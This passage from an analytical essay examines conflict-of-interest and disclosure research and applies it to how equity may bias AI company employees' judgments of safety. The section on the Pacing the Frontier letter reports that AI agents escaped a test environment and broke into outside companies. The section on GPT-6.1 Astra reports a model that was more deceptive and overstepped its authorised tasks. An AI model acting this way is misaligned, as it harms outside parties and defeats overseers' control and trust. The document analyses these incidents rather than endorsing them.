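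| Experiment and condition | Accepted the conflict | Average advice above the true number | Listeners who guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 pairs, no disclosure | 63% | 62 | 14% |
| 101 pairs, compulsory disclosure | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| 248 pairs, no disclosure | 39% | 57 | 30% |
| 248 pairs, compulsory disclosure | 16% | 23 | 51% |
| 248 pairs, voluntary disclosure | 24% | 32 | 52% |

Advice improved because fewer advisers had a conflict of interest. Advisers who accepted a conflict did not become significantly more honest when they had to disclose it. In the larger experiment, they overstated the number of dots by about 145 whether or not disclosure was compulsory.

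Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure. Every adviser who refused the conflict told the listener so, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed that they had. Listeners knew when an adviser had chosen to say nothing, but outside the laboratory, people may not notice that a disclosure is missing.

Most advisers who refused the conflict in the smaller experiment gave ethical reasons. They earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it, so they do not seem to have refused in order to make more money. But the difference was only about $1.50, and the experiments do not show how many advisers would give up a large part of their income to avoid having to disclose a conflict.

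### Sanctions and competition for clients

Advisers may also behave better if listeners can punish them. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 202 students as investors and advisers. Each investor received 100 points and decided how many to put into a risky asset. Investing paid off only if the investor guessed close to a hidden number, 32. Advisers knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so an unbiased suggestion was the midpoint, 38. If the investor put anything into the asset, the adviser earned a bonus of 0.4 points for every point of the investor's guess.

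Some investors could also choose to penalise bad advice. If they lost money and the advice was more than 10 away from the true number, they paid 10 points and the adviser lost 25. The results were as follows:

| | Average distance of advice from 38 | Average error of investor's guess | Investor's earnings in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden conflict, no sanctions | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Hidden conflict, sanctions | 20 | 23 | 102 |
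| Disclosed conflict, no sanctions | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosed conflict, sanctions | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure with sanctions significantly improved both the advice and the guesses. Disclosure alone did not significantly improve the advice, but did not make it worse. Church and Kuang suggest that advisers wanted to appear unbiased because they would lose their bonus if an investor refused to invest. Without sanctions, 22 percent of investors refused when they knew about the conflict, and none did when it was hidden.

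An adviser who persuaded an investor to guess 100 instead of 38 would gain 0.4 × 62 = 24.8 points, slightly less than the fine. But only 15 percent of investors chose to use sanctions when the conflict was disclosed, so the average fine for bad advice would have been under 4 points. Advisers may have overestimated the risk of a fine, or disliked the prospect of one more than the expected loss would justify.

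Reputation is a milder check on advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020), advisers estimated the values of two jars of coins, A and B, over many rounds. They earned 75 cents whenever a client chose them, and another 50 cents if the client then picked jar A. Clients rated their adviser from one to five stars, and other clients saw the average rating. An adviser with one more star than a rival was about 32 percentage points more likely to be chosen.

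Most jars appeared once as A and once as B, so the researchers could compare an adviser's two estimates of the same jar. Advisers did not value a jar more highly as A when the conflict was hidden, but they valued it 52 cents higher as A when clients knew about the conflict. Concern for their reputation seems to have kept the advisers' advice honest until disclosure made it worse.

The evidence for that change is not strong. The 52-cent gap is only marginally significant (p = .099) in the analysis that accounts for each adviser making many estimates. The published standard errors imply that the difference between the two conditions, about 63 cents, has a standard error of roughly 37 cents. Disclosure also made clients about 10 percentage points more likely to pick jar A after hearing the same estimates. Deck and Tracy suggest that some clients wanted to help their adviser, much as choosers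 did in the die-roll experiment.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on a profession's norms. In another 2019 paper, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah found that disclosure can reduce bias where the norm is to put clients first and increase it where the norm is to look after oneself. This is because disclosure reminds advisers of what others expect of them.

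### Lies that listeners can detect

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that experiments favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that advisers are lying. In Church and Kuang's experiment, advisers knew the range containing the number and were automatically fined for bad advice if the investor had chosen sanctions. In Koch and Schmidt's, advisers knew the true value to within an even narrower range, and listeners later received feedback that exposed false advice. Cain and Banker make a similar objection to some of Sah's medical scenarios, in which advisers knew which option was better for the patient.

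A physician who recommends an expensive drug usually has some reason to think it will help. If the patient does badly, nobody can easily tell whether the physician was biased or the illness was hard to treat. Cain and Banker argue that most conflicts of interest involve well-meaning people who cannot be objective, so sanctions that depend on proving a lie will rarely apply.

The objection is fair, but it also limits what the original experiments can show, because the private estimates in the house-price experiment indicate that most of the exaggeration was deliberate. Cain and Banker concede that their side sometimes studied intentional bias too, but stress that listeners in those experiments could not be sure of it. Sah and Loewenstein's dot experiment supports that distinction. The advisers knew the exact number, so their exaggerations were lies, yet disclosure still backfired when listeners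 had no way to catch the lies.

None of these experiments establishes how disclosure works when advisers sincerely believe their biased advice. Such advisers have less need of a moral licence, because the advice already seems honest to them. But they could be more tempted to exaggerate strategically. A physician convinced that a drug is excellent may overstate its benefits to keep the patient from discounting advice the physician believes is sound.

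Researchers could use the motorcycle case to test whether disclosure helps against a bias that the adviser does not recognise. They could ask people who learned their side before reading the file to advise others who have not read it, and tell only half of those listeners which side their adviser was on.

### Patients, peer reviewers and payment laws

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised field experiment in which patients received letters about their physicians' ties to industry. The letters increased patients' knowledge of those ties but, according to Deck and Tracy's summary, did not affect whether patients kept their appointments or how much they trusted their physicians. Describing the ties as a risk or as a benefit made no significant difference either.

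Patients may see little reason for concern. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey about cancer trials in which more than 90 percent of patients expressed little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Some patients may also have few other physicians available, so keeping an appointment does not necessarily mean they ignored the letter.

Experts do not necessarily respond to disclosures more than patients do. A study of reviewers for a medical journal found that disclosures had no effect on their recommendations, even when a paper's authors had reported conflicts, according to a Carnegie Mellon University announcement by Maderer (2019). Nor did the disclosures change reviewers' ratings of features such as methods, conclusions and objectivity. Reviewers may have judged the work on its merits, or they may have been unable to tell how a conflict had affected it.

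Laws that make payments public could still help if they change what physicians and companies do. One sign of this is that generic prescribing by nurse practitioners rose modestly after the reporting rules expanded. Deck and Tracy cite a study by Guo and Sriram (2017), which found that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. If the law had only weakened the influence of companies selling branded drugs, generic prescriptions should have held steady or risen, so physicians may have become more cautious about prescribing in general.

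Disclosure laws have had mixed effects on payments to physicians. Sah and Loewenstein report that drug companies' marketing spending in the District of Columbia, including gifts to physicians, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010 under a law requiring companies to disclose it. They could not tell whether physicians had turned down the gifts or companies had stopped offering them. Deck and Tracy cite Guo and colleagues (2017), who found that the national disclosure law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay more money to fewer physicians. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2019), who found that in states that required companies' payments to be posted publicly, payments fell for physicians who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

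Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters large conflicts of interest more than small ones, because a paid holiday looks worse in public than a free pen. The rise in larger payments counts against this. Physicians with valuable contracts may have decided the money was worth the embarrassment, or companies may have shifted spending from lunches for occasional prescribers to the physicians who mattered most to their sales.

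## The financial stakes and public judgments of AI company employees

Physicians who gave paid talks or consulted on the new blood thinners received an average of $38,261 over three years. Many AI company employees now have millions of dollars tied up in a single firm. They also know more than outsiders about their employer's safety record, including incidents, test results, release decisions and whether it kept its commitments. Regulators and the public therefore have good reason to ask what these employees think and to wonder how much their wealth affects their answers.

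### Pay in shares and options

Leading AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which employees typically earn in instalments over several years (vesting). People who leave early usually give up whatever has not vested. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grants both stock options and restricted stock units. The units turn into shares once the employee meets conditions such as staying for a set time.

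Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them to investors at $83 each. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the final prospectus lists options on about 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. At $83 each, that comes to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. These figures don't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, and former staff may hold some of the equity.

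Most employees have much less than the average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) quotes estimates from Hill.com that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million and up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million. If so, an employee in the middle of the range has around $10 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more.

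Staff could sell only 10 percent of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that holders of restricted stock have to wait for later dates to sell more. Employees who learn of a serious incident before the public does may also be unable to sell, because insider trading law forbids trading on important confidential information. Keeping the shares is therefore weak evidence that an employee trusts the company.

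Some of the money will go to charity. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The company has also offered, in job advertisements, to match employees' donations of equity, at one time three to one on up to half of a grant and later one to one on up to a quarter. A cofounder who keeps the pledge has a fifth as much personal wealth at stake, but may still want a high share price so that the causes they support receive more.

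OpenAI was still a private company in late 2026, so its staff mostly depended on sales that the company arranged to turn their shares into cash. In August it completed a $7 billion sale at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026). *IPO前再套现* (李) reports that former employees could sell too, and that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing but had not announced a date. Before the August sale, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

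Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's staff receive Meta shares. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so a setback in AI would probably cost these employees a smaller part of their equity than it would cost employees of companies that depend on AI. Dina reports that Google owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, which gives DeepMind's researchers a small stake in the success of a rival whose safety record they might be asked to judge.

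### What a fall in the share price would cost

An option is worth the share price minus the price the employee must pay, or nothing if the share price is lower. Suppose an early Anthropic employee has 100,000 options at the average price of $2.91, and a later one has 100,000 at an invented price of $70. The table shows what their options would be worth before tax if they used them at the first day's closing price of $97.17, and after two possible falls:

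| Share price | Early employee | Later employee |
|---|---|---|
| $97.17 | $9.43 million | $2.72 million |
| $87.45 (10% lower) | $8.45 million | $1.75 million |
| $48.59 (50% lower) | $4.57 million | $0 |

A 10 percent fall in the company's share price costs the early employee and the later employee about $972,000 each. That is a tenth of the early employee's equity but more than a third of the later employee's, so the person with less money can have more reason to worry about bad news.

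Suppose the early employee is thinking of publicly criticising how the company handled an incident. If her criticism made a 10 percent fall in the share price one percentage point more likely, it would cost her about $9,700 on average. The financial risk from losing her job is larger. If a quarter of her options have not vested, dismissal would cost her $2.36 million, so even a 2 percent chance of dismissal would cost her about $47,000 on average.

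She avoids these consequences of speaking by keeping her opinion to herself. Her opinion could still be biased, because a serious accident might cost her millions and she would prefer to think one is unlikely. Her holding also gives her a reason to want problems found and fixed before they cause an accident.

### Exit agreements and whistleblower protection

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. The agreements also barred them from disclosing this condition, and employees who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

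After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The same summer, Anthropic said that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

The episode shows that ex-employees' silence before mid-2024 is weak evidence of what they believed. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is much better evidence of sincerity, since he expected it to cost him most of his savings. But few people make that kind of sacrifice, and their views may not be typical of those who signed.

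Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that build the most advanced AI models. Companies may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Anthropic's staff gained further protection when the company listed its shares, because federal law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

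These protections are narrow. They do not give employees a general right to tell a journalist that their company is careless, and confidentiality rules still apply to most of what employees know. A researcher who thinks a release was slightly too risky, but not illegal or catastrophic, has little legal protection for saying so publicly.

### Views of risk inside and outside the companies

In 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey of more than 1,000 American AI experts. About six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten at private companies. One would expect a gap in this direction if employment made people more favourable to the industry, and the respondents had no obvious reason to lie.

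The difference could also have other causes. People who distrust AI companies may prefer to work at universities, and people inside companies may have seen precautions that outsiders have not. Many of the private companies do not build advanced models. The comparison is between employers, so it cannot separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of having colleagues, loyalties and a job in the industry.

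Such a gap could also arise partly because the most worried employees leave. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months before August 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, then joined Anthropic. Kokotajlo told Fortune he suspected that many of the others who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AI with general human-level abilities but was not ready for the consequences.

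Suppose that 50 of 100 safety researchers distrust their employer. If 40 of those 50 leave, along with 10 of the others, only 10 of the remaining 50 distrust it. A survey would show that distrust had fallen from 50 to 20 percent, even though nobody had changed their mind. A survey at the company that hired the leavers would show the opposite change.

No published study isolates the effect of equity on what AI company employees believe about risk. Anthropic's rapid growth could make one possible, because people who joined a year apart to do similar work may now have very different amounts at stake. Researchers could show them identical safety test results, labeled as either Anthropic's or an unnamed company's, and compare their private ratings. Any difference between the groups might still arise because those who joined earlier were more committed to the company from the start.

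### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI company employees sometimes support positions that could cost their employers money. On 28 July 2026, staff at several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) later put the total at 1,324. The dismissed OpenAI researchers discussed below count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers.

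A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Signing the open letter was some evidence of sincere concern, since slower development could reduce the value of the signers' shares. But it probably took little courage, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed and, according to SmarterX, both companies issued statements of support. In its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI says that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

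The request was also modest. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a call for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, so signers did not have to support a slowdown now. They could also sign without criticising their own company's safety record. A slowdown that bound every company might even protect the leading companies from competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for its share sale as accepting a slowdown only if the whole industry takes part.

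An earlier 2026 letter about military uses of AI conflicted more directly with the employers' commercial interests. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly 1,000 employees urged Google and OpenAI to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Both companies were then reportedly negotiating a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the employees were opposing a deal their employers seemed to want. The dispute was about acceptable uses of AI, though, rather than how well the companies controlled its risks.

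### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

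This shows that people with a financial stake in OpenAI can reach an unwelcome conclusion about its products and act on it. It is weaker evidence that their judgment was unbiased, because releasing the model could also have hurt the business. Customers have little use for an agent that deceives them, and another incident so soon after the Hugging Face break-in could have been very expensive. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders cannot see how many borderline results the company judged acceptable in the models it released.

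### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident independently. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It also told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details.

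The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

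Similar disputes had occurred before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes two dismissals in 2024, and KFGO reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied. Outsiders cannot tell from these cases whether OpenAI punishes criticism or whether safety staff are more likely to break confidentiality rules because they handle sensitive material and talk to outside groups.

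The October dismissals could make speaking look more costly even if OpenAI's account of them is entirely correct, because employees respond to what they think happened. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak and no longer know what the rules allow. If an employee with $2.36 million in unvested equity thinks the chance of dismissal has risen from 1 to 5 percent, the expected cost rises from about $24,000 to $118,000.

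The dismissals reveal much less about what employees believe. Staff who stay silent may be satisfied with OpenAI's safety record, afraid to speak, or bound by confidentiality. The three researchers were willing to disagree with the company while working there, but they had chosen careers in AI safety and may have been unusually concerned about it from the start. They now also have reputations to defend. Their letter is partly favorable to OpenAI, since they describe the company's work with outside auditors that summer as one of their proudest achievements.

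### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can reduce their dependence on employees' opinions by letting outsiders see the same evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators more access. The table shows the terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and that OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

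| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | The evaluators, though OpenAI can ask for delays |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories | Confidential information |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's agreement with METR went ahead, although the dismissed researchers had feared that the company would use their firing as a reason to end that work.

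These evaluators do not have an employee's share options, but they may have other conflicts of interest. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. If that is still true, METR, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, does not depend on fees from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic was an investor in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing Anthropic's main rival.

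The companies also choose their evaluators and agree to the terms. An evaluator whose work depends on seeing unreleased models may worry about losing access after publishing a harsh report. If a company removes a passage for security reasons, readers also have to trust either the company or the evaluator that the missing material would not have changed the conclusion.

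## How far the findings apply to AI company employees

Without a direct test of how equity affects AI company employees, the next best approach is to check whether their workplaces share the conditions that produced bias in the settings researchers have studied. Most of those settings were laboratories or older professions, but one was a large technology company.

### Google employees betting on Google

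Between 2005 and 2007, Google ran markets in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or whether the company would open an office in Russia. They bet play money, which Google turned into raffle tickets every quarter, and the prizes were worth about $25 to $100 per active trader. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed the bets of 1,463 employees.

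The price of a bet works as a forecast of how likely an outcome is. In markets with two possible outcomes, the one better for Google was priced at a 46 percent chance on average but happened only about 20 percent of the time. Overall, employees overpriced good news by about 10 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

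Employees showed this bias only on questions they could influence, such as product quality and deadlines. They did not overestimate demand for Google's products. An AI company's safety record is also largely its employees' own work, so this finding is more relevant than most. But some traders may have bid up their own projects to impress managers, and the small prizes gave them little reason not to.

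The overpricing was 4.4 points larger on the day after a 2 percent rise in Google's shares. Owning shares might cause this, but a rising price can also put a whole office in a good mood. New employees were more optimistic than longer-serving ones, who had probably gained much more from their shares. That counts against money as the main cause, although longer-serving employees also had more time to learn from their mistakes.

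*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the published version of the study, confirms the optimism at Google. It also finds that prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company were more accurate than the companies' own expert forecasts, with an average squared error up to 25 percent lower. Employees' judgments can therefore be biased and still be more accurate than the alternatives.

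### Seven conditions compared

The table sets the main conditions at AI companies beside the findings that bear on them:

| Condition | At an AI company | Relevant finding | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Often millions of dollars | Raising a 15-cent commission a hundredfold made no clear difference | Probably more, but the evidence is weak |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about what counts as safe enough | Learning of a commission early mattered only when advisers could find an excuse | More |
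| Timing | Employees know about their equity before they see most of the evidence | Knowing one's side early led to more failed settlements, but the 2019 replication found a much smaller effect | More |
| Accountability to an employer | Managers control pay and promotion | Agents leaned towards their client even on a fixed fee | More |
| Feedback on errors | Quick for everyday faults, slow or absent for disasters | Google's traders became less biased with experience | More on questions about disasters |
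| Reward for accuracy | Few employees earn more for accurate forecasts | Higher pay for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking about wheat prices | Little difference |
| Selection | Safety teams attract worried people, but the most worried may leave | About half the gap between advisers who chose different information orders came from who they were | More or less |

The size of the stake is the hardest condition to compare. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This suggests that large sums matter, but the published ratings may not match what the analysts believed.

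The value of Anthropic employees' shares has also changed quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later. A fall to $1 trillion would reduce a $10 million holding to $5.7 million. If employees became more critical of the company's safety record as the price fell, with no new evidence about safety, that would suggest their shares had affected their views.

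The case for expecting bias is strongest when the question is ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that a person's opinion of Anthropic depends on which parts of its conduct they care about most and what they think would be sufficient. In Nolan's article, a spokesperson says Anthropic has remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre, while Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows believe it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An employee who wants to approve of the company can apply the more lenient standard without denying any fact. There should be less bias on a much clearer question, such as whether the company published a report it had promised.

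Some employees form their views before they have a stake. Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, before joining Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he considers himself lucky to have published many of his core views on AI first. That resembles reading the case file before learning which side one is on. He can compare his later opinions with what he published, but he will see most of the evidence about Anthropic's own conduct after joining.

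Accountability can also either reduce bias or increase it. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people reasoned better when they expected to justify their views to others. An employee who expects questions from a sceptical reviewer may also reason better, but one who expects them from a manager eager to release a product has more reason to prepare a case for releasing it.

### Arguments that equity matters little

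Carlsmith's post led to a public argument about whether people who evaluate AI models should own shares in the company that makes them. One reader thought that avoiding such a stake was among the most basic precautions for an evaluator. An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that its value accounted for only a tiny fraction of their bias, and that friends, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being an insider all mattered far more. When arguing inside the company for commercially costly choices, the employee had not noticed their equity affecting the decision.

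Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Moore and colleagues' experiments support that objection, since the agents in them underestimated their own bias. But the experiments also support the employee's main point, because the agents were biased without any financial stake in their client's success. Both people may be right, since equity could have an effect that employees cannot detect and still matter less than their role and their colleagues.

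Sincere belief in the company's mission could also bias judgment, even without a financial stake. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about two years later, describes its staff as altruistic in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) but argues that their altruism makes some compromises easier to justify. People who think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, even if that means compromising somewhat on its safety principles, and they would still have that reason if they gave away all their shares.

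Zarkesh's own views shifted further after he left and talked to people at other companies and in AI safety. He may have escaped a bias or learned things he had not heard inside the company. He had also made a costly decision to leave, which gave him a reason to believe it was right.

Safety staff differ from most participants in the experiments because their job is to find faults. If people come to favour the side they work for, an employee whose task is to break a model's safeguards may overestimate how easy they are to break. That could offset some of the bias from holding equity. It is less likely to correct judgments of the company as a whole, because the same employee may think a firm that pays people to find faults must be responsible.

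The laboratory stakes were tiny, which is another reason for caution, but larger stakes would not necessarily have less effect. Someone with $10 million may care less about the next million than a participant cared about a dollar, or may care enormously about a fortune that depends on one company.

### Which answer does equity favour?

Stressing danger could be profitable for an AI company if it makes the company's products look powerful or leads to laws that hold back its competitors. This complicates the comparison so far, which is based on the assumption that equity makes employees want to call their company safe.

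On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. Under his proposal, companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Sacks argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that big companies could absorb but makers of small, specialised models could not.

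That argument depends on compliance taking a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion and 40 percent at one with $50 million. VandeHei and Allen note in reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies' motives. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects the view that no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

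Sacks may be right about who would benefit. But if equity explains both why employees call their company safe and why they call AI dangerous, it could explain anything they say, so it doesn't help outsiders decide which statements to discount.

The direction of the incentive is fairly clear for employees' judgments of their company's safety record, but unclear for their judgments of AI risk in general. Warning that AI could kill everyone may attract investors and lead to favourable laws, while admitting that the company released a model that failed the company's own tests is much less likely to do either.

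Supporters of an incentive explanation should make it testable by stating in advance a prediction that follows from it but not from sincere concern. Sacks's argument depends on costs that fall mainly on smaller competitors, so it predicts that Anthropic would lose interest in the same rules if Congress exempted small companies. If Anthropic kept supporting the rules, his explanation would be weaker.

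Another test is whether a company makes sacrifices without asking its competitors to make them too. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has since pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Capture does not explain this well, because no competitor had to wait. But delay can also protect a company from an expensive accident, so it does not prove that Anthropic's judgment was free of commercial motives.

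Employees' own choices can also test the explanation. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, report that OpenAI employees' political donations favored the side backed by Anthropic, their main competitor, over the side backed by their own boss. This is evidence against the theory that employees support whatever their company's leaders want. It might still fit the theory that they support whatever raises the value of their shares, if they expected stricter rules to protect OpenAI as well.

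Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. His safety concerns led him to quit, so losing his stake cannot have caused them. His case shows that equity does not always prevent an employee from judging the company harshly, but we can learn little from it about employees who stayed.

### What a biased verdict is worth

A motive for believing a claim does not make the claim false. If an employee with $10 million in shares says that a model passed a safety test, the shares have no effect on whether it passed. The employee's motives matter mainly when outsiders can't see the test results and have to rely on the employee's word, because a bias makes that word less reliable.

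Probability shows how much reliability is lost. Let p be the probability, before anyone gives a verdict, that a company's safety record is good. Let h be the chance that a judge calls a good record good, and f the chance that the same judge calls a bad record good. After a verdict of "good", the probability that the record really is good is

p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

If good and bad records are equally likely (p = 0.5), a verdict of "good" from a judge with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2 raises the probability that the record is good to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent. If a stake makes the judge more lenient, so that h = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the same verdict raises it only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 64 percent.

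The table adds two more invented judges, an outsider with little information and no stake, and an insider with excellent information and a stake:

| Judge | Calls a good record good | Calls a bad record good | Probability of a good record after "good" | Probability after "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Same judge with a stake | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Poorly informed, no stake | 65% | 35% | 65% | 35% |
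| Very well informed, with a stake | 97% | 40% | 71% | 5% |

The biased insider's verdict is more informative than the unbiased outsider's, whether it is favorable or critical. Disqualifying everyone who has a stake could therefore leave the public worse informed. Criticism from a biased judge is also slightly stronger evidence than criticism from an unbiased one, because the biased judge would have preferred to give a favorable verdict.

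That last result depends on knowing the direction of the bias. Suppose listeners think the stake is equally likely to have made the judge too lenient, calling 90 percent of good records and 50 percent of bad ones good, or too harsh, calling 50 percent of good records and 10 percent of bad ones good. Averaged over the two possibilities, the judge calls 70 percent of good records and 30 percent of bad ones good. A "bad" verdict then lowers the probability that the record is good only to 30 percent, instead of the 17 percent it would be if listeners knew the judge was lenient. For the same reason, critics inside AI companies lose much of their credibility if the public thinks that alarm about AI is good for business.

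### Why more employees may not help

Averaging many opinions reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a company deserves 50 out of 100 for safety, but its employees' estimates average 60, with individual estimates typically differing from 60 by about 20 points. The average of 100 independent estimates would typically fall within about 2 points of 60, and the average of 10,000 within about 0.2 points. The larger survey would look more precise, but its result would still be about 10 points too high.

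Employees can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. If the correlation between any two employees' errors is ρ, then the opinions of n employees are worth only as much as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With ρ = 0.3, a thousand employees are worth about 3.3. If they all rely on the same misleading internal report, ρ is close to 1 and they are worth hardly more than one.

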